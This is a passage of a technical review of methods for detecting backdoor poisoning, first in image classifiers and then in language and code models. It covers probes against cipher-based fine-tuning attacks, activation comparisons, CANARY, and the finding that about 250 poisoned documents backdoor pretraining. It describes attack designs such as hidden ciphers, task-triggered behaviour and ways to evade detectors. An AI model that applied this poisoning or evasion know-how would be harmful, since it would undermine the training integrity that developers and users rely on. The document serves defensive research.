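ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that selects the most suspicious samples in each batch, and it raises the variance only on those. The inner loop feeds the outputs of an ordinary network trained on the suspect data into a much smaller network with 128 hidden units. The small network is trained to output 0 for reference samples and 1 for suspect ones. Clean suspect samples look like the reference samples, so it can't clearly separate the two, and the samples with outputs closest to 1 are mostly poison.

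To set the final threshold, ASSET fits a bell curve to the half of the dataset with the lowest losses, then flags every sample that is extremely unlikely under that curve. This again assumes that poisoned samples are a minority, but of the whole dataset rather than of each class.

Using a reference set of 1,000 unlabelled clean images, ASSET found an average of 95.8% of the poisoned images across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 1.5% of the clean images. When half of the dataset was poisoned, it missed at most eight of 25,000 poisoned images. An attacker who knew every detail of the detector, including the reference set, could reduce the share of poisoned images found to as little as 36%. If the attacker didn't know which network architectures the defender would use, ASSET still found at least 83%.

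### Later tests of both methods

Confusion training and ASSET did much worse in some tests by other researchers. The table gives the average share of poisoned samples found on CIFAR-10, followed by the false positive rate. In the tests from *RPP*, one class is larger than the other nine.

| Test | Attacks | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 11 | 99.0% / 1.4% | Not tested |
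| Pan and colleagues | 7 | 83.5% / 5.0% | 95.8% / 1.5% |
| *RPP*, large class 2 times the size | 10 | 74.8% / 13.3% | 62.2% / 26.0% |
| *RPP*, large class 100 times the size | 10 | 3.7% / 6.5% | 8.0% / 6.1% |

In tests by Pan and colleagues, confusion training found at least 95% of the poison in each of six attacks but failed on a seventh, Narcissus, which accounts for most of its lower average. The researchers explain that the Narcissus trigger is closely tied to the target class's features, so scrambling the labels of clean images also disrupts what the network learns about the trigger. Confusion training also found no poison when half the dataset was poisoned, possibly because its settings suit lower poisoning rates.

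The results from *RPP* are more worrying because real datasets rarely have classes of equal size. *RPP* used each method's recommended settings and didn't tune them for unequal classes. It argues that when classes are unequal, statistics computed over many samples mostly describe the largest class. If that class keeps all 5,000 of its CIFAR-10 images and the others shrink to 50 each, it makes up 92% of the clean data.

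*DeDe* (2024), which introduces a competing detector, tested ASSET on image encoders trained without class labels. ASSET's inner loop made its results unstable, so the researchers reported results from the best training epoch, which a defender couldn't have identified. Even so, ASSET gave no protection against backdoors in CLIP, where a few missed images are enough for the attack to work. Pan and colleagues had not tested ASSET on CLIP.

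### What separability depends on

Whether poisoned and clean activations separate can vary, even for the same attack. Tang and colleagues designed an attack whose backdoor works for only one source class, and Qi and colleagues tested it on two datasets. Each cell shows the share of poisoned samples detected, followed by the false positive rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
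| Spectral signatures | 25.3% / 4.4% | 98.7% / 25.3% |
| Activation clustering | 0% / 4.5% | 99.5% / 9.6% |
| SCAn | 0% / 1.6% | 100% / 2.6% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 2.0% | 0% / 5.5% |
| Confusion training | 100% / 1.5% | 98.5% / 2.4% |

SPECTRE found all of the poison on CIFAR-10, where activation clustering and SCAn found none, and the reverse happened on traffic signs. The poisoning rate may also have differed between the datasets, but these results show that a detector can fail even when the activations contain a usable signal. A detector's failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence that the poisoned and clean activations are inseparable.

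How well poisoned and clean activations separate also depends on the network. For one of the attacks designed to reduce separation, Qi and colleagues' plots show much clearer groups with a standard ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) than with a small ResNet-20 (270,000 weights). Jebreel and colleagues found that the layer matters too.

How the network is trained can matter even more. Pan and colleagues poisoned 20% of a dataset with a blended trigger and compared training a network from scratch with retraining only the last layer of a pretrained one. The table shows the share of poisoned samples detected.

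| Detector | Trained from scratch | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| SPECTRE | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The attack still succeeded 94% of the time on the pretrained network, so the backdoor worked even though the older detectors could not separate poisoned activations from clean ones. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since the retraining used about 4,500 images instead of 50,000.

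A defender may be able to improve separation without designing a new detector. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) keeps existing detectors, including activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE, but trains the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights at which the error stays low even if the weights change slightly.

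Attacks that rarely succeed provide the clearest evidence that training can create separation. Pan and colleagues tested two backdoors that succeeded less than 20% of the time on a network trained without labels. Beatrix found less than 3% of the poisoned images for each, compared with 73% for a third attack that usually succeeded. ASSET found at least 91% for all three. Ordinary training had done little to make the network respond to the two weak triggers, but the poisoned images still differed enough from clean ones for ASSET to find them by training a network on that difference.

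## Language and code models

Chen and colleagues could cluster film reviews one class at a time because every review had one of two labels. Many language models learn from prompts paired with written responses, which have no such labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that a technique that works on images often fails on language because the data and the models are structured differently.

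### What changes with text

Without classes, the defender has to compare each sample with the whole dataset or find another way to group the samples. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 samples includes 500 requests for a poem, and 100 of those are poisoned. The poisoned samples make up 20% of the poem requests but only 1% of the dataset. By the k-means formula, separating them requires a shift of 2.0 standard deviations among the poem requests and 8.0 in the whole dataset. Differences between tasks, such as writing poems and writing computer code, make the poisoned samples even harder to separate in the whole dataset.

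The attacker's goal can also be a phrase, a style or an action like writing insecure code, rather than a wrong class. There may be no separate trigger, in which case the task itself sets off the behaviour. For example, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) added poems that mentioned Guatemala to one model's training data, and the model then named the country in 87% of its own poems.

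The attacker's goal affects which layers are likely to be useful. In an image classifier, a successful attack makes the final-layer activations for a stickered stop sign resemble those for a speed-limit sign. In a text model, there may be no clean samples with the attacker's response, and so no clean activations for the poisoned samples to merge with. But if the attacker wants the model to obey harmful requests, the response starts like any other helpful answer, and late activations may resemble those of clean samples.

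Language models also produce far more activations to record. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. The public model Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token in each, so a sample of 200 tokens produces about 131 million activations.

### Which tokens and layers to record

In a model that generates text, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Activations at tokens before the trigger therefore contain no information about it. Detection methods often use the last token's activations because they can reflect the whole text.

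Averaging activations over 200 tokens can dilute a trigger that affects only one of them, just as averaging over an image dilutes a small patch. Averaging makes more sense for a style that affects the whole response, or for models such as CodeBERT, which read code in both directions, so a trigger can affect every token.

Activations for a training sample can be recorded at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the response. Those at the end of the prompt reflect what the model is about to generate, while those at the end of the response also reflect what the attacker wrote. Someone checking prompts to a deployed model can use only the activations at the end of the prompt.

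The choice of layer seems to matter less than in image networks, at least for some detectors. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, so information from one layer can remain available in later ones. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trained detectors on different layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and they did worse only near the start and end of the network. The researchers chose layer 32, which was slightly better than the rest. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tried nine layers of a much smaller model and got perfect scores from layer 4 onwards. The detectors in both papers used either labelled examples or a second model for comparison. A detector with neither could depend more on the layer.

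*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plots hidden-layer activations at the last input token for a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The activations followed different paths through the middle layers for different backdoors, but in the final layer the triggered inputs formed clusters well away from the ordinary ones. This separation would be expected if no clean sample has the attacker's response. However, the plots use t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but can distort the distances between groups.

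### Spectral signatures on code models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests the method on models that summarise Python functions. The attacker adds a trigger that doesn't change what a function does, and replaces the function's summary with a fixed sentence saying that it loads safely from disk. The paper cites an earlier study in which people checking by hand recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned code.

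The attacks used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of code, a grammatical trigger varies the code at random, and an adaptive trigger depends on the function around it. Without a defence, all three succeeded every time, even with 1% of the dataset poisoned.

The researchers varied three settings of the defence:

- the number of directions *k* used for the score (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50);
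- the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5);
- the share of samples to remove (10% or 15%).

This gives 28 combinations, which were tested on nine attacks. The table compares attack success after retraining for the best combination on each attack and for the usual settings, which are ten directions and a removal share of 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

| Trigger | Share of dataset poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
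|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The paper counts the usual settings as suboptimal for six of the nine attacks and reports an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, but the table shows an improvement for only five. The average matches the sum of those five improvements divided by six, so it seems to include one attack that both settings stopped completely. The researchers also picked the best settings after seeing the results, which a defender can't do.

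The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the defender used at most three directions, and 10.8% of the time with ten or more. Rare poison adds little variance, so its direction can rank behind those that reflect ordinary differences between functions, such as length. The paper recommends few directions for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time on average with few directions and 82.2% with many, and each average had a margin of error of more than ten points.

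On average, CodeBERT was better at detecting fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 was better at detecting adaptive ones. The two models also missed different samples. For adaptive triggers, the poisoned functions that CodeBERT missed were longer on average than the ones it caught, while those that CodeT5 missed were shorter.

The researchers suggest judging a setting by the share of the remaining samples that are clean, because this tracked attack success better than the share of poison found. The two measures are closely related. If a share $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, and the defender finds a share $R$ of the poison by removing a share $r$ of the dataset, the clean share of what remains is

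$$1 - \frac{p(1-R)}{1-r}$$

At a given poisoning rate, the clean share and the share of poison found should therefore rank settings almost identically. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's results at 5% poisoning, where the rank correlation with the defence's success is 0.57 for the clean share and −0.05 for the share of poison found. A defender can't compute either measure in practice.

A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model that generates code, with 1% of the dataset poisoned. Better settings reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive triggers and from 100% to 50% for grammatical triggers. But for grammatical triggers, the clean share of the remaining data was the same to four decimal places under both settings, so better detection can't explain the drop. All the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a very small test set. With fixed triggers,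 the defence removed about 92% of the poison under either setting, and the attack still worked every time.

### Filtering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further on a smaller dataset. As with images, the defender has the samples and can delete suspicious ones before using the model. *GradSentry* (2026) introduces a filter that uses gradients. It compares this filter with CUBE, a 2022 method that clusters hidden-layer activations, and GraCeFul, a 2025 method that clusters gradients. The paper describes GraCeFul as the previous state of the art.

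Gradients have an advantage when there are no class labels. A sample's gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to make the sample's response more likely, so it depends on both the prompt and the response, while activations at the end of the prompt don't depend on the response. *GradSentry* uses a poisoning rate of 10% by default, so a good result at that rate is weak evidence of how well the method detects rare poison.

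A defender can also look directly for the response the attacker wants the model to give. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters responses by their words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the dataset. Poisoned responses tend to cluster because they share the attacker's content, while clean ones are more scattered. The method needs no activations, but it should work less well if the attacker wants a style or an action that can be worded in many ways. Clustering the whole dataset at once used too much memory and gave unstable results, so the method filters the samples first.

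### Linear probes

A linear probe easily overfits 22 verified samples, but a defender with many more labelled examples can use one. If $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$ at layer $l$, a common form of probe computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_l(x) + b)}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the defender flags $x$ if the result exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In the toy traffic-sign network, a probe with weights (0, 4) and a constant of −2 gives an ordinary stop sign a score of 0.12 and a stickered one 0.77.

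*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* uses probes to protect services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher using harmless text, then trains it on harmful questions and answers written in the cipher. In one cipher, EndSpeak, the last words of a poem's lines form the hidden message, so someone reading the training samples would see only poems.

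The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on harmless datasets and on several ciphers. They trained one probe on the last-token activations from many of these models, then compared it with three other monitors: a standard moderation filter, a separate AI model, and the fine-tuned model itself. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each monitor flagged and the highest share of harmless prompts it flagged on any one dataset.

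| Monitor | StartSpeak | EndSpeak | Five substitution ciphers | Harmless prompts flagged, worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 34.1% |
| Separate AI model | 45.8% | 80.7% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4% | 88.5% | 99.7–99.9% | 14.0% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 99.3% | 96.8–100% | 0.4% |

StartSpeak hides the message in the first word of each line. The probe's training data didn't include EndSpeak or two of the substitution ciphers, so what it learned carried over to new ciphers. But a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, and adding a single family of ciphers improved it greatly.

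The benchmark has no harmless prompts written in cipher, so it is unclear from these results whether the probe recognises harm or partly just recognises encrypted text. The researchers also didn't test attackers who try to evade the probe. Such an attacker would have to hide more than one direction in the activations, since new probes still worked perfectly after the researchers removed the directions that earlier probes used, up to at least the first 100.

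These tests screened prompts to fine-tuned models, not the samples used to fine-tune them. The paper suggests that a provider could also reject whole datasets based on probe scores. It would probably have to fine-tune the model first, because the original model hasn't learned the cipher. Even then, a probe for harm should not flag the samples that teach the cipher, because they are harmless.

### Finding the prompts that set off a backdoor

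To find prompts that make a downloaded model misbehave, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare it with a public model that they assume is clean. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour, and the two models should still differ on prompts that involve the trigger.

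The score adds up the differences in direction at the final prompt token over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left( 1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) \cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert \, \lVert h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert} \right)$$

Here $h_l^{\text{sus}}$ and $h_l^{\text{ref}}$ are the activations of the suspect model and the retrained clean model at layer $l$. The score is about 0.46 if the two vectors are 10° apart at each of 30 layers, and about 4.0 if they are 30° apart.

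The researchers tested eight models with backdoors. On average, prompts with the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Related prompts also scored high, which can help someone who doesn't know the trigger. One model produced a Voldemort quote when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they scored about six standard deviations above normal.

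To imitate a search without knowledge of the trigger, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. They count the top 5% as unusual, which would be about 26 groups even if the model were clean, so a person must look for a pattern among the highest-ranked groups. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search easier than it would be with an ordinary collection of prompts.

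An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, this lowered the score but also damaged the backdoor, which then worked at most 48% of the time. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method may behave differently on much larger ones.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how much harder the task is without a second model. The researchers studied a model that an attacker had poisoned through human feedback, a training stage that rewards responses people prefer. The model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. They recorded activations from every layer at the start of the model's answer and reduced their dimensionality with principal component analysis.

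The triggered prompts separated from the rest when they made up 313 of 939 prompts, but not when they made up 10 of 636. Zhong and Raghunathan also built directions from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. These directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but not triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Haselhorst and colleagues included the same poisoned model among the eight they tested, and its triggered prompts scored 95 standard deviations above normal. The activations therefore contained a strong signal, but finding it took a comparison with another model.

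Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark in which the F1 score of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 depends on the share of positive examples. A detector with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% on both datasets would have an F1 score of 0.70 on the balanced data and about 0.04 on the data with 1% positives.

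Their own method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of the difference. It then checks whether any token's activations lie unusually far along one of these directions. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1%. It doesn't need any triggered prompts to find the directions, so it avoids the problem that made principal component analysis fail.

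### Judging a whole model

CANARY, Parekh's method, asks whether a fine-tuned model learned from any harmful data at all. It gives 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of last-token activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which represents a vector as a combination of a few learned features, then breaks down the difference $\Delta h$. CANARY removes the features linked to writing style and measures what is left:

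$$S(x) = \left\lVert \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \right\rVert^2$$

Enc converts the difference into features, mask sets the style features to zero, and Dec converts the rest back into an activation vector.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, and reports that CANARY reached an AUROC of 1.000 with as little as 1% harmful data. The model didn't give harmful answers until the share reached 7.5%, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. Training on a harmless change of persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY doesn't just detect fine-tuning in general.

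The perfect score at 1% comes from this one model. In tests on other models with 5% harmful data, the AUROC was only about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. It was also between 0.82 and 0.86 for Qwen when Parekh used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. LoRA is popular because it takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so an attacker may use it without trying to evade detection.

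The AUROC compares the scores of individual prompts on a suspect model with their scores on a model known to be clean. It doesn't measure how well CANARY would separate clean models from contaminated ones. Two fine-tuned models could differ on every prompt for reasons other than harmful data.

Parekh's explanation of the result also depends on the score rising in proportion to the share of harmful data, but the gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% and 3.67 at 20%. A proportional gap would be 20 times as large at 20% as at 1%. With the values the paper gives, its formula also predicts an AUROC of only about 0.62 at 1%. Something other than the amount of harmful data may be producing much of the gap.

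Sun and colleagues found little benefit from hidden layers for identifying which task an attacker had poisoned. They fine-tuned 108 models on 1,000 clean samples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones, then ranked 141 possible tasks by how much each model had changed from the original. They measured the change in several ways and counted how often the poisoned task was in the top three.

| Measure of change | Poisoned task in the top three, of 108 models |
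|---|---|
| Probabilities of the next token | 73 |
| Output of the last attention layer | 29 |
| Activations of the final layer | 25 |

Guessing would succeed for about two models, so the activations contained some information, though less than the output probabilities. In this comparison, the output probabilities were computed from up to 30 prompts per task and the internal measures from only five. With the same five prompts, the output probabilities still succeeded for 66 models.

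Using the internal measures, the researchers identified the poisoned task in all 108 models when they compared the changes with those in clean fine-tuned models. But this result may only reflect which tasks a model was trained on. In a separate test with three tasks, the measure based on attention outputs also ranked the task first in models trained on clean examples of it.

These results don't rule out better features. Sun and colleagues averaged activations from the end of the network over many tokens, whereas CANARY uses one token from a middle layer. But Parekh's own comparison shows no advantage for hidden layers in detection either. CANARY and a measure based on output probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.96 for recognising harmful prompts.

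### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a larger model as for a smaller one, even though the larger model is trained on more text. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

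In one study, researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random text, so that a successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

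The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. They also continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

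A near-constant number is bad for detectors that need poison to form a visible share of the data. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are about as long, the k-means formula gives the following shifts for 250 poisoned documents:

| Model | Documents in the training data | Share poisoned | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 7 million | 0.0035% | 135 |
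| 13 billion parameters | 155 million | 0.00016% | 630 |

The required shift grows with the square root of the number of documents. Spectral signatures have the same difficulty with rare poison. Sorting the documents by topic first would help only if the poison fell within a very small topic. Detection is more promising in fine-tuning datasets. In a set of 10,000 samples, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.5%, and a shift of about five standard deviations would be enough.

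Detectors that score each document separately don't need poisoned documents to make up a noticeable share of the data. They would still flag mostly clean documents, but this does little harm in pretraining, where text is plentiful. If a detector ranks 150 of the 250 poisoned documents among the most suspicious 0.1% of the data, deleting that 0.1% removes about 155,000 documents, nearly all of them clean. It leaves 100 poisoned documents, which were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. The attacker could respond by planting 625 documents, so that 250 would remain after filtering at the same detection rate.

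The defender would still need to know what to look for. Several of the methods above get this information by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. If the poison entered during pretraining, the original model has the backdoor too, and much of the difference these methods rely on could disappear.
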